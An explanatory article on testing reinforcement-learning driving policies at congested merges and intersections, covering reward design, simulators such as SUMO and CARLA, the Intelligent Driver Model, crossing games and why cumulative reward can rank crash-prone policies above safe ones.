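# Evaluating reinforcement-learning driving policies at congested merges and intersections

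## Learned driving policies, rewards and simulators

A driving policy is the rule an automated vehicle uses to turn what it observes into steering, braking, acceleration or a choice of manoeuvre. Engineers can write this rule by hand or have a computer find it through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Training takes far more practice than anyone could safely collect on real roads, so nearly all of it happens in simulation. Evaluation is a separate step that checks whether the finished policy hits anything, how narrowly it misses, how long it takes, and what it forces other drivers to do. These questions matter most at merges and intersections in dense traffic, where vehicles compete for the same piece of road.

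### The learning loop at one merge

One example is the simulated motorway on-ramp in *Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging under Stochastic Communication Latency* (Tabrizian, Huang and colleagues, 2024). One car, the ego vehicle, starts on the acceleration lane and must merge into the adjacent traffic. At each 0.1-second step, the policy receives an observation containing the ego vehicle's position and speed and the relative positions and speeds of up to 30 surrounding vehicles. A roadside sensor supplies the data on the other vehicles up to two seconds late, so the policy also receives the length of the delay and a list of its recent actions. The policy returns an acceleration and a lane-change decision. The simulator then moves every vehicle forward one step, computes the reward and returns the next observation. Each run, called an episode, ends when the car reaches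 its goal, collides or runs out of time.

Training aims at the sum of the rewards over an episode, called the cumulative reward or return. Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. In the standard form, which *A Review on Reinforcement Learning-based Highway Autonomous Vehicle Control* sets out, the policy should maximise the expected value of

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ (the discount factor) a number between 0 and 1. An early merge study, *Anti-Jerk On-Ramp Merging Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), used γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for a completed merge. Seen from the start of the episode, a merge that takes 100 steps is then worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37, and a merge that takes 200 steps only 0.13. The study therefore has no separate penalty for slowness, since the discount already favours finishing early.

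How much a discount factor reduces the value of later rewards depends on the length of a step. With ten steps a second, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces a reward ten seconds away to 37% of its value. With one step a second, the same reward keeps 90%. Policies trained with the same discount factor can therefore have very different planning horizons if their step lengths differ.

The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its internal weights. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes a common arrangement with two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return from a given situation. After each step, the training program adds the reward just received to the discounted estimate for the new situation, then subtracts the estimate for the old one. Suppose the critic estimated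 a return of 100 for the old situation. The car slowed to move in behind a lorry, received a reward of 1, and reached a situation with an estimated return of 105. The difference is 1 + 0.99 × 105 − 100, or 4.95. Because it is positive, the program changes the actor's weights to make slowing slightly more likely in similar situations. A negative difference would make it less likely. Tabrizian and colleagues used a related method, soft actor-critic, which also rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, and ran it for 7 million steps, about eight days of driving.

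Safety, courtesy and the law affect how a reinforcement-learning policy drives only if the designer includes them in the reward or adds something outside the reinforcement-learning loop to enforce them.

### What goes into a merge reward

Most designers write the reward as a weighted sum. A typical one for a merge looks like this:

reward = w₁ × progress + w₂ × speed − w₃ × jerk − w₄ × closeness − w₅ × collision

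Progress is the distance covered since the last step. Without a progress or speed term, a policy could score quite well by stopping on the ramp to avoid collisions. The two terms have much the same purpose, and many rewards contain only one of them. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) scales the speed term so that the lowest permitted speed earns 0 and the highest earns 1. Jerk is the change in acceleration from one step to the next, and penalising it makes the ride tolerable for passengers. Crashes are rare and come too late to teach the policy much, so the closeness term penalises a shrinking gap before a crash happens. The collision term is a single deduction when vehicles touch, and a collision generally ends the episode.

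Beyond this core, rewards vary considerably. Tabrizian and colleagues add bonuses for merging and for reaching the goal, and deduct for needless lane changes and for running out of time. Teng and colleagues penalise cars for merging late on the ramp. The reward in *Z-Merge* (2025) also falls when a car adds to the queue on the main road or in the acceleration lane, so it partly accounts for other people's delay. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that rewards often omit comfort altogether.

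The designer chooses the reward weights, which set how much of one aim the policy will give up for another. In highway-env, a small open-source simulator, the Farama Foundation's *Merge* task has default weights of −1 for a collision, 0.2 for speed, 0.1 for keeping to the right-hand lane, −0.05 for a lane change, and −0.5 for when cars on the ramp have to travel below their target speed. The ego vehicle in this task is already on the main road and has to make room for merging cars. Comparisons of "merging" results should therefore take into account which side of the merge the policy was driving on.

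The simulator then rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1 because, according to the Farama Foundation, when rewards are negative a policy may earn a higher return by crashing early and ending the episode. This incentive is one of several flaws that make the return a poor measure of driving.

### What the policy decides, and what sits beneath it

Abouelazm and colleagues distinguish policies by the level at which they act. Some policies choose manoeuvres. For example, Teng and colleagues trained a policy that chooses among five options (change lane left, change lane right, speed up, slow down, hold speed), and conventional controllers turn the choice into steering and acceleration five times a second. Other policies plan a path for the next few seconds, which a controller then follows. Policies at the lowest level set steering, throttle and brakes directly.

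A tester needs to know the level because the layers underneath may account for some of the performance. Tabrizian and colleagues put a safety controller between their policy and the car. It adds a minimum gap to v²/(2b), the distance needed to shed the closing speed v at a fixed braking rate b. If the real gap is smaller than that total, the controller overrides the policy, for instance with full braking. Without the controller, the car collided in 8.18% of episodes in light traffic, 14.84% in medium traffic and 2.40% in heavy traffic. With it, the figures were 0.40%, 0.00% and 0.00%. Someone who saw only the second set would probably credit the neural network with low collision rates that came in good part from the controller's braking-distance rule.

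The controller does not fully explain the results, though, because an older learned policy that the same researchers rebuilt and fitted with the same controller still collided in 9.78% of heavy-traffic episodes. The policy and the controller need to be tested both together and separately.

Comfort raises the same problem. In *Comfort by Construction* (2026), the simulator restricts some policies to actions inside a fixed comfort band. A smooth ride under such a policy therefore results from the band, and is little evidence of how the policy would drive without it.

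### Simulators

Driving simulators fall into two broad groups. Object-level simulators represent the road as lanes and moving boxes and give the policy positions and speeds as numbers. Camera-rendering simulators draw the scene and give the policy images or other sensor data. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) notes that detailed rendering is slow, while large-scale reinforcement learning needs fast simulation.

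SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility) belongs to the first group and came out of traffic engineering. Users specify how many vehicles per hour enter each lane, and the program generates the traffic. For the merge above, Tabrizian and colleagues took lane flows and desired speeds from recordings of US Highway 101, and tested at flows from 360 to nearly 1,500 vehicles per hour in each lane. The learning program usually runs separately and exchanges data with SUMO through an interface called TraCI, as in *Autonomous vehicle decision and control through reinforcement learning with traffic flow randomization* (2024). Highway-env is lighter and easier to modify. Its default merge contains only four vehicles besides the ego vehicle, according to the Farama Foundation's source code, so researchers who want dense traffic have to add more.

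Two newer object-level simulators start from real scenes. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) uses recordings that the robotaxi company Waymo has published. Each scene lasts nine seconds. The first second comes from the recording, and the simulator generates the rest. PufferDrive uses the same recordings and is built for speed. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that it runs roughly 9,000 times as many steps per second as nuPlan, an established benchmark that also draws on recorded driving. The policies in *Comfort by Construction* trained in PufferDrive for 2 billion steps of a tenth of a second, or more than six years of driving. The weakness of these simulators for studying congestion is that nine seconds is long enough to watch one car merge but too short to see a queue build up behind it.

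CARLA is the best-known simulator that renders the scene. It runs on a video-game engine, models suspension and tyre friction, and produces camera, radar and lidar (laser-ranging) data in different weather and light. Delavari and colleagues found around 100 peer-reviewed studies that used it for reinforcement learning. A policy tested in CARLA can fail because it did not detect a car. Object-level simulators normally rule out this failure unless the tester deliberately hides, delays or corrupts the numbers given to the policy, so a good score in one does not show that the vehicle's perception works.

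### Who drives the other cars

Whatever the simulator, something has to drive the surrounding traffic. The oldest solution is a formula, and the most widely used formula is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000) to reproduce jams on German motorways. It gives a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed Δv:

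acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (D/s)²]

D = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

On an empty road, the gap is so large that the last term in the brackets vanishes. The car starts from rest with acceleration a, then accelerates less as it nears its desired speed v₀. The exponent δ, usually 4, determines how late this reduction comes. With a car ahead, acceleration also depends on the ratio of the desired gap D to the actual gap. The desired gap is the sum of a standstill distance s₀, the distance covered in a chosen time gap T, and an extra allowance when the car is closing on the one in front. This allowance depends on a and the comfortable braking rate b. Treiber and Kesting give typical motorway values in *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies*: v₀ = 120 km/h, T = 1 s, s₀ = 2 m, a = 1 m/s² and b = 1.5 m/s².

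With those numbers, a main-road car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) has a desired gap of 22 m behind a vehicle at the same speed. If the ego vehicle merges 10 m ahead of it, also at 20 m/s, the formula gives 1 − 0.13 − 4.84, or braking of about 4 m/s². The simulated driver brakes at once because the IDM has no reaction time. Treiber and Kesting regard the model as closer to adaptive cruise control than to a human driver. A late cut-in that causes no crash in simulation might therefore cause one with a distracted human driver.

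The IDM is also collision-free by design. A car travelling at speed v, a distance s from a stationary queue, must brake at a rate of at least v²/(2s) to stop in time. The IDM brakes at roughly the square of that rate divided by the comfortable braking rate, b, so it brakes harder than necessary whenever the required rate exceeds b. At 20 m/s and 50 m from the queue, the required rate is 4 m/s², but the IDM brakes at nearly 11 m/s², which is more than an ordinary car's tyres can deliver. Unless the simulator caps braking, IDM vehicles can therefore avoid collisions that a real driver could not.

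IDM traffic also varies with the parameters chosen. The defaults in the Farama Foundation's *Behavior* documentation for highway-env include a time gap of 1.5 s and comfortable braking of 5 m/s², so highway-env's drivers leave more room at a steady speed and brake much harder than textbook IDM drivers. The formula covers only the response to the vehicle directly ahead, so lane changes need a second rule. This is often MOBIL, which permits a change if the new follower would not have to brake too hard and the gain in acceleration is large enough.

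Log replay is the second way to control the traffic. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements exactly, so their behaviour is human but does not respond to the ego vehicle. If the policy arrives two seconds earlier than the original driver did, a recorded car may run straight into it. Waymax offers a compromise in which each vehicle stays on its recorded path but the IDM adjusts its speed. The policy in *DriveZero* (2026) trained on equal numbers of replay and IDM scenes. The third option is a learned model, either a network that imitates recorded drivers or, in self-play, copies of the policy itself. The choice of traffic model can greatly change the result, because a policy may learn to exploit the particular behaviour of the traffic it trains with.

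Replay is easy to confuse with open-loop testing. In an open-loop test, the evaluator shows the policy a recorded moment, compares its action with the human driver's, and moves on to the next recorded moment regardless. A policy that brakes slightly too late each time therefore never gets closer to the car in front. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what happens next, so small errors can add up to a crash. Fu and colleagues compute all their measures in closed loop, including collisions, leaving the road and progress along the route. A replay test in which the ego vehicle really moves is closed-loop for that vehicle, but the traffic around it still does not respond. This is a serious limitation at a merge, where each driver's move depends on the other's.

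The evaluation starts with choosing the scenarios and the other drivers. The tester then counts collisions and other outcomes over enough episodes to trust the rates, and measures near misses, rare severe cases, delay, discomfort and the burden on other road users. It makes sense only after that to combine the results, look at individual failures, and check the simulation against real traffic and vehicles.

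## Why congested merges and intersections are hard tests

A car following its lane can handle almost any uncertainty by slowing down. The vehicle ahead is usually visible, and braking too early delays the car by a few seconds. At a merge or intersection, the car has to enter road that other drivers are also using, and slowing down may make it miss the only safe gap.

Crashes at intersections killed 10,462 people in the United States in 2024, 27% of the 39,254 killed in all crashes, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026). The share was 34% in urban areas and 17% in rural ones. *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, from the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, reports that half of the 10.9 million vehicles in police-reported crashes were in crashes at or related to an intersection. Entrance and exit ramps together account for only 3%, but ramps are also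 a small part of most journeys. These figures don't measure the risk of a single crossing or merge.

### A lane that runs out

A car on a ramp has to merge into traffic within seconds, as Schester and Ortiz point out in *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whereas drivers can usually put off an ordinary lane change.

The traditional way to decide when to enter is gap acceptance. The driver or program waits for the first gap in the target lane that meets a minimum safe length, then enters. Whether this works depends on the traffic.

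Suppose the ego vehicle has 150 m of ramp left. It is 5 m long, travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and is level with a car in the target lane. Traffic in that lane moves at the same speed with 60 m between bumpers, or about 830 vehicles an hour. With the textbook IDM values of a 2 m standstill distance and a 1 s time gap, each driver wants 17 m to the car in front. The ego vehicle therefore needs a gap of 39 m, made up of 17 m ahead, 17 m behind and its own length, so every gap in the lane is long enough. To reach the nearest safe position, it has to drop back 22 m. It can brake at 2 m/s² for 2 s, hold 11 m/s for 3.5 s, and accelerate back to 15 m/s in 2 s. This takes 7.5 s and about 90 m of ramp, which leaves 60 m, or 4 s, to steer across.

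*Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) describes a forced-merge test in CARLA with realistic dense traffic. The lane beside the ramp had a measured average of 0.055 vehicles per metre and a flow of 0.3646 vehicles per second, which is one vehicle every 18 m, moving at 6.6 m/s (24 km/h). If the cars are 5 m long, the average gap is 13 m. At this speed each driver wants 8.6 m to the car in front, so a safe merge needs a gap of 22 m to fit the merging car with 8.6 m on either side. The same 150 m of ramp now lasts nearly 23 seconds instead of ten, but the extra time helps little when one gap after another is too short.

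Stopping at the end of the ramp makes merging harder. A car that pulls away at 2 m/s² takes 3.3 seconds to reach the speed of the traffic and falls 11 m behind it in that time, so it needs a gap of about 33 m. The merge becomes possible if the driver behind the chosen gap makes room. Slowing by 2 m/s for 4.5 seconds widens the gap by 9 m, which is just enough. Real gaps vary, so the ego vehicle may find a large enough one without help, but it cannot count on this.

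In *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019), Isele simulated even tighter traffic, with 4.8 m cars and average gaps as small as 2.4 m, and noted that cars using methods based on estimating gaps may wait forever. Passing a merge test in light traffic shows that a policy can find a gap, but the policy may never have had to get another driver to open one.

### Guessing what the other driver will do

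A driver in the target lane who sees the ego vehicle edging over may let it in, ignore it or speed up to keep it out. Isele built simulated drivers who do all of these, depending on how far over the ego vehicle has moved. Each driver ignores the ego vehicle until it reaches one randomly drawn threshold, then moves forward to block it, and gives way once it reaches a second. Because a driver who blocks at first may yield a moment later, the ego vehicle can find out whether the driver will yield only by trying to merge. Isele's planner therefore rejects any attempt that would end in a collision if the other driver did not yield, so the ego vehicle must have a way back into the ramp lane.

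The ego vehicle acts on a guess about what the other driver will do, and that driver is also guessing about the ego vehicle. A policy can observe positions and speeds but not intentions. Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues measured the effect of this limitation in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019). They gave every main-road driver a hidden cooperation level c between 0 and 1. The driver makes room if the ego vehicle's estimated time to the merge point is less than c times the driver's own. For example, a driver six seconds away with c = 0.5 yields only to a car that will arrive in less than three seconds. A driver with c = 0 never yields, but the two may drive identically until the first one makes room.

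In 1,000 simulated merges in traffic moving at about 5 m/s, a policy that received only positions and speeds collided 2% of the time. A policy that also received a running estimate of each driver's willingness to yield collided about 0.6% of the time, roughly the same as one given the true values. Drivers' hidden intentions therefore seem to explain most of the first policy's collisions. However, the estimate had an advantage it would not have on a real road, because it used the same driver model that generated the traffic.

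### Blocked views and several conflicts at once

Some of the vehicles a policy must respond to may be completely out of sight. Suppose a car waiting at a side road needs four seconds to cross a main road where traffic travels at 14 m/s (50 km/h). It needs a clear view of at least 56 m. If a parked van cuts that to 30 m, a vehicle just out of view can arrive in little more than two seconds. Because more training cannot reveal whether the hidden stretch of road is empty, the policy has to creep forward for a better view, accept some risk or stay where it is.

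*Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving using Reinforcement Learning* (Hoel, 2021) addresses this choice with a method that estimates how widely the results of each decision could vary. A policy using this method could balance risk against time at simulated intersections with blocked views. A test with perfect visibility leaves this problem out. Human drivers have trouble with it too. In NHTSA figures reported by the trade publication Global Highways, turning with an unclear view was a factor in 7.8% of intersection crashes, and wrongly anticipating other road users was a factor in 8.4%.

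Intersections can also require a car to yield to several streams of vehicles or pedestrians at once. A car turning across oncoming traffic may need a gap in that traffic and, at the same moment, a clear pedestrian crossing on the road it is entering. If each is clear 30% of the time and the two are independent, both are clear only 9% of the time. A third independent stream that is also clear 30% of the time lowers this to 2.7%. Waiting for every stream to clear can take a very long time, but going when only one is clear can leave the car stopped in the path of another.

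The number of possible futures also grows quickly. If the ego vehicle and four others can each speed up, hold their speed or slow down, there are 3⁵, or 243, combinations at every step. Isele kept the calculation manageable by having the planner consider interactions with one vehicle at a time and assuming the rest would not react. That assumption is reasonable for a single merge gap but harder to defend in the middle of a busy crossing.

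### A crossing as a game

Two cars, A and B, reach a crossing without signals at the same time. Each can go or wait. If one goes and the other waits, the first loses no time and the second loses three seconds. If both wait, each loses five seconds and they have to start again. Suppose a crash is as bad as losing 1,000 seconds. In the table, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B goes | B waits |
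|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −1,000, −1,000 | 0, −3 |
| **A waits** | −3, 0 | −5, −5 |

Two outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither driver could do better by changing alone. In one, A goes and B waits, and in the other, B goes and A waits. Either is a good crossing, but the drivers can't tell from the table which one to choose. They crash if each expects the other to wait, and neither moves if each expects the other to go.

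The drivers could also choose at random. With these payoffs, each driver goes 0.5% of the time in equilibrium, so both wait in 99% of rounds. If they repeated the choice after every mutual wait, it would take about 100 rounds on average before anyone moved. Even with both drivers this cautious, the first movement would be a crash roughly one time in 400.

On real roads, priority rules, arrival order and small movements forward usually settle who goes first. A policy can also learn one of the stable outcomes from its training traffic. If the simulated drivers always yield, the policy learns to go, and it may then crash into a driver who has learned the same thing. This is one reason some researchers train against drivers who reason to different depths about each other.

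Schester's dissertation, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Autonomous Driving Highway On-Ramp Merge* (2023), applies a similar game, chicken, to merging. Schester argues that two drivers with the same style are more likely to collide than two with different styles. Two timid drivers at a crossing just sit at their stop lines, but on a ramp they may both slow down, stay level with each other and collide where the lanes join. Copies of one policy have exactly the same style. Schester and Ortiz mention a real case of poor coordination between similar vehicles, in which Waymo cars honked at one another while arranging themselves in a car park overnight.

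Stalemate also occurs in training. When Bouton and colleagues trained a policy in dense traffic from the start, it learned to avoid collisions by staying still on the ramp and never merging. They avoided this by training in sparser traffic first. Even a planner given every driver's true cooperation level, which had no collisions, ran out of time in a significant number of merges. Evaluations therefore need to measure over-cautious driving separately from collisions.

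### What no single car can guarantee

Schester and Ortiz start from an earlier result that, they say, shows collision-free controllers are impossible when cars act separately and without coordination. The argument, in Schester's dissertation, uses a board game in which two lanes of blocks join at a merge point, with one car in each lane. On every turn, both cars move at once by one, two or three blocks, which represent slowing down, holding speed and speeding up. They collide if they land on the same block.

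Suppose two cars are level, one block short of the merge point, and each has three possible moves. They collide if they choose the same move, as they do in three of the nine combinations, so neither car can rule out a collision on its own. If one car starts a block further back, only two of the nine combinations end in a collision, and the rear car can rule out a collision on that turn by moving a single block.

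In the game, when the two cars start level, neither can rule out a collision by its own choice. This is a weaker claim than Schester's conclusion that a collision is "unavoidable" if two vehicles are close together and neither knows the other's action. Even the weaker claim assumes that there are only two cars, that they move simultaneously, and that neither can predict or communicate with the other. It also assumes that stopping is against the rules and that the car on the main road cannot change lanes.

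These assumptions exclude much of what keeps real merges safe. If the cars had an agreed order, with the merging car always moving one block and the other always moving three, they would never meet. Schester also shows that the cars can avoid a collision if one can predict the other's move and has enough choices left. Real drivers have priority rules and can watch each other continuously, although a car that is already committed may not be able to brake in time. The result therefore means that a tester should not expect one car's policy to prevent every collision from every starting position, but it does not prove that automated merging must be unsafe.

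In the 2024 study, Schester and Ortiz asked how close a learned policy could get to the best possible result. The policy controlled only acceleration, between −5 and 4 m/s². In the simpler version, one merging car met two cars in the traffic lane, which held their speed, accelerated at random or followed a learned policy. The researchers varied the ramp length from 10 to 100 m and the starting offset between the merging car and the nearest traffic car from −20 to 20 m, and recorded the collision rate for each combination.

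On ramps of 60 m or longer, the policy never collided from any offset. At 50 m, it collided in 2% of tests at one offset. At 40 m, it collided in 44% of tests at the worst offset, and at 30 m it collided in every test at some offsets.

Even an ideal controller could not have avoided many of those failures. Schester and Ortiz calculated where such a controller would crash, in some cases assuming that the traffic car held its speed. On a 30 m ramp, it would crash at every offset from −1 to 3 m. The learned policy came close to the ideal controller's performance but did not match it. From a level start on a 40 m ramp, for example, an ideal controller could avoid the collision, but the learned policy crashed in 20% of tests.

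The fuller version had two merging cars and at least two in the traffic lane. A merging car in front limits how far the ego vehicle can speed up, so it may not be able to avoid a collision by accelerating. Collision rates on the 50 m ramp reached 60% at the worst offset. These percentages are not directly comparable with those from the simpler tests, because the fuller tests used only gaps of 5, 15 and 25 m between traffic cars, while the simpler ones went up to 100 m. With gaps of 15 m or more, the results were again close to ideal. However, on the longest ramp, the policy collided in half the tests that started at an offset of −20 m and in none at any other offset, so a tester who tried only a few starting positions could easily have missed the failure.

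The fuller table also leaves out the traffic cars that react using a learned policy, and much of the difficulty of merging comes from other cars' reactions. Schester and Ortiz compared their policies with ideal controllers rather than with people, and they say it is unclear whether any work on ramp merging has reached human performance.

### What each road layout tests

Tian, Lin and colleagues compare motorways, ramps, roundabouts and unsignalled intersections in *Evaluating Scenario-based Decision-making for Interactive Autonomous Driving Using Rational Criteria* (2025). On a motorway, the policy mostly has to keep its speed up without hitting anyone. The other layouts, and turns across oncoming traffic, each add a different demand.

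| Layout | What the car must do | Where it can wait | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-ramp merge | Match the traffic's speed and change lanes before the ramp ends | On the ramp, for a limited time | Finding a gap or getting a driver to open one |
| Unprotected turn | Turn across oncoming traffic without a signal that stops it | Before crossing the oncoming lanes | Judging several streams at once |
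| Unsignalled crossing | Settle who goes first, then clear the junction | At the edge of the junction | Priority, blocked views and stalemate |
| Roundabout | Enter, choose a lane and leave at the right exit | Before entering | A chain of decisions that affect one another |

The roundabout differs most from the others. In the two-lane example that Tian and colleagues describe, a car bound for the first exit can stay in the outer lane. For the second exit, the inner lane is shorter but brings a risk from vehicles behind. For the third, the car has to move into the inner lane and then back out near the exit. A policy may enter the roundabout well and still fail because it chose a lane it could not leave in time.

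Collisions at intersections can also be more severe than those at merges. Vehicles at a merge travel in roughly the same direction, so a collision is likely to be a sideswipe or a rear-end crash. At an intersection, one car may hit the side of another at full speed. In NHTSA's 2023 figures for all roads, about 0.5% of angle crashes were fatal, compared with 0.15% of rear-end crashes and 0.11% of sideswipes. Two policies with the same collision rate may therefore pose very different risks of death if one was tested at merges and the other at intersections.

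Traffic signals remove some of these conflicts by controlling who goes first. But unsignalled intersections are the most common type in the United States, and signalled ones account for only about a third of intersection deaths, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *About Intersection Safety*.

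## Why cumulative reward cannot judge a policy

A high return means that a policy scored well on the reward its designer wrote, which may not measure good driving. A tester should therefore audit the reward before trusting any score based on it. The audit takes only some arithmetic, and a designer can do it before training starts.

### Comparing a crash with a parked car

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks for rewards and applied them to 19 earlier publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten of the 19 in detail and wrote to the researchers for information missing from the publications. They could calculate the return of a given trip for nine of the ten. The exception was a task in which collisions appeared to be impossible.

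One check compares a car that drives faultlessly until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost everyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return.

For example, the reward that came with CARLA in 2017 gives 1 point per metre of progress and a little for gaining speed. It deducts up to 2 points for crossing into another lane and a very small amount for collision damage. Knox and colleagues assumed a 1 km route and a speed of 60 km/h. A car that crashes halfway gets 500 points for distance and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane, for a total of 501. A parked car gets 0, so this reward would rank a policy that crashed on every trip above one that never moved.

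These results are dated, since the nine publications appeared between 2017 and 2020. One of the rewards was for a racing video game, where road-safety standards do not apply. The checks still work on any reward with a known formula.

### The crash rate that a reward accepts

A reward can pass that comparison even if a policy that crashes often still scores well under it. A second check is to calculate the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same average return.

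Suppose a reward pays 1 point for progress, spread evenly over a 1 km route, and deducts 5 for a collision. A finished trip scores 1, a parked car scores 0, and a crash halfway scores 0.5 − 5, or −4.5. If a policy finishes a share p of its trips and crashes halfway on the rest, it matches the parked car when

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−4.5) = 0

This gives p = 0.818, or 4.5 finished trips for every crash. The car covers 4.5 km on the finished trips and 0.5 km on the failed one, so driving scores better than parking as long as the policy crashes less than once every 5 km.

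For any reward, the two steps are:

finished trips per crash = (parked return − crash return) / (finished return − parked return)

km per crash = (finished trips per crash + 0.5) × route length in km

In the example, a finished kilometre earns 1, so the accepted distance in kilometres always equals the collision penalty. A designer who wanted no more than one crash in 100,000 km would need a penalty of 100,000.

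Knox and colleagues found only two rewards that scored the parked car above the crash, and under both, a policy could crash very often and still score as well as the parked car. Isele and others wrote one of them in 2018 for crossing intersections. It deducts 0.01 for every 0.2-second step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for a completed crossing. Crossing 20 m in four seconds scores 0.8, crashing halfway scores −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit scores −1. Compared with waiting, about five crossings offset one crash, so a policy that crashes every 110 m scores about as well as one that never moves.

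The time limit affects this result. Isele's team allowed 60 seconds in scenarios with blocked views, so waiting out the limit there loses 3 points instead of 1. If a crossing still takes four seconds, fewer than two successful crossings offset a crash. A policy could therefore crash more often where the car could see less and still outscore one that only waited, although the collision penalty was the same.

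Under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy that crashed roughly once per kilometre would score as well as a parked car. According to Knox and colleagues, that is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The comparison is rough because it multiplies the police-reported crash rate for the age group by 37 to allow for alcohol, and simulated collisions may include minor contact that nobody would report to the police. The first version of the paper gave the ratio as 4,666. Even if the ratio is wrong by several times in either direction, a policy could crash more often than those teenagers and still match a parked car under any of the nine rewards.

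### Weights that differ from paper to paper

More recent rewards use very different collision penalties. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) gives −3,000 as a typical value, while *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses −0.75. The size of a penalty matters relative to the other terms in the same reward, because multiplying every term by 1,000 would multiply every return by 1,000 and leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

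The same check can be applied to the self-play reward and to two others, from *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025). The table includes only the reward terms for reaching the goal or hitting a vehicle, and assumes that a parked car scores 0.

| Reward | Reaching the goal | Hitting a vehicle | Finished trips that offset one crash |
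|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* | 25 | −10 | 0.4 |
| *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* | 100 | −50 | 0.5 |
| *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* | 1 | −0.75 | 0.75 |

On this count, a policy can crash more than once for every finished trip and still outscore a parked car under all three rewards. The risk-aware reward is even more lenient because it also deducts points at every step according to the distance left to the destination, so a parked car keeps losing points. The ethics-aware reward deducts 15 for leaving the road, more than for hitting a vehicle, so a car that could avoid a collision only by driving onto the verge would score better by crashing. In the self-play study, a car can carry on after a collision, so one that hits another vehicle and then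 reaches its goal scores 0.25, still more than a parked car. Those agents are meant for simulation, where a crash hurts nobody, but the same reward would be a poor basis for judging a real vehicle.

Returns from different papers are therefore not comparable, and sometimes returns within one paper are not either. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) gives speed a weight of 0.7 when it scores merging and 0.5 when it scores leaving the motorway, so a higher return on one task does not mean the policy is better at it. The study also separately reports collision and success rates, which have the same meaning in both tasks.

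### A better score without fewer collisions

Comparing returns can mislead even when the policies come from one experiment. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, trained three policies to cross unsignalled intersections in CARLA. The policies had the same network design, learning method and amount of training, but different rewards. The basic reward covered progress, traffic rules and how the episode ended. The second added terms for lane position, a steady speed and a smooth ride. The full reward also penalised risky closeness to other vehicles, partly using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for minimum safe distances. The researchers then tested the policies at three intersections that had not appeared in training. These are the results in the heaviest traffic:

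| | Basic reward | Style and comfort added | Risk also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | −1.73 | −1.04 | −0.10 |
| Success | 21.2% | 36.3% | 48.4% |
| Collision | 61.9% | 62.7% | 38.8% |
| Left the road | 16.7% | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| Time-out | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

With the style and comfort terms, the return rose by 0.69 but the collision rate barely changed. The policy had stopped leaving the road and completed more crossings instead. This is an improvement, but someone who saw only the return might well assume the car had become less likely to hit another vehicle.

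The policy with the full reward had the highest return and the fewest collisions, so ranking by return correctly identified the safest of the three here. But the return did not show that this policy still crashed in more than a third of episodes. With half as much traffic, the same policy had a positive return, 0.78, and crashed in 19.6% of episodes.

Abouelazm and colleagues also do not specify whether they calculated these returns with the reward each policy was trained on or with one reward for all three. If they used three different rewards, the returns cannot rank the policies. Under the stated weights, a success adds at least 25 points and a collision subtracts at least 25, so returns should vary widely between episodes, but the standard deviations are all below 3. The researchers may have rescaled the returns. The outcome percentages are easier to trust because they do not depend on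 any weights.

### What a sum or an average can hide

Cumulative reward can rank a policy that sometimes crashes above one that never does. For example, if a finished merge earns 1 point, minus a small deduction for delay, and a crash loses 5 points, a patient policy that finishes all of 1,000 merges but loses 0.1 points on each for delay averages 0.90. A hasty policy that loses nothing for delay, finishes 984 merges and crashes in the other 16 earns 984 − 80 = 904 points, a slightly higher average of 0.904.

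A much larger penalty would reverse that result, but it would not make the average reliable. If a policy crashes once in 100,000 merges, a test of 1,000 merges has only about a 1% chance of including a crash, so even a very large penalty will usually not affect the average.

Two policies can also have the same average reward even though they serve passengers very differently. Knox and colleagues imagine a reward equal to the share of the route covered. One car always stops halfway, while another finishes half its trips and never starts the rest. Both average 0.5, although most passengers would much prefer a cancelled trip to being left halfway.

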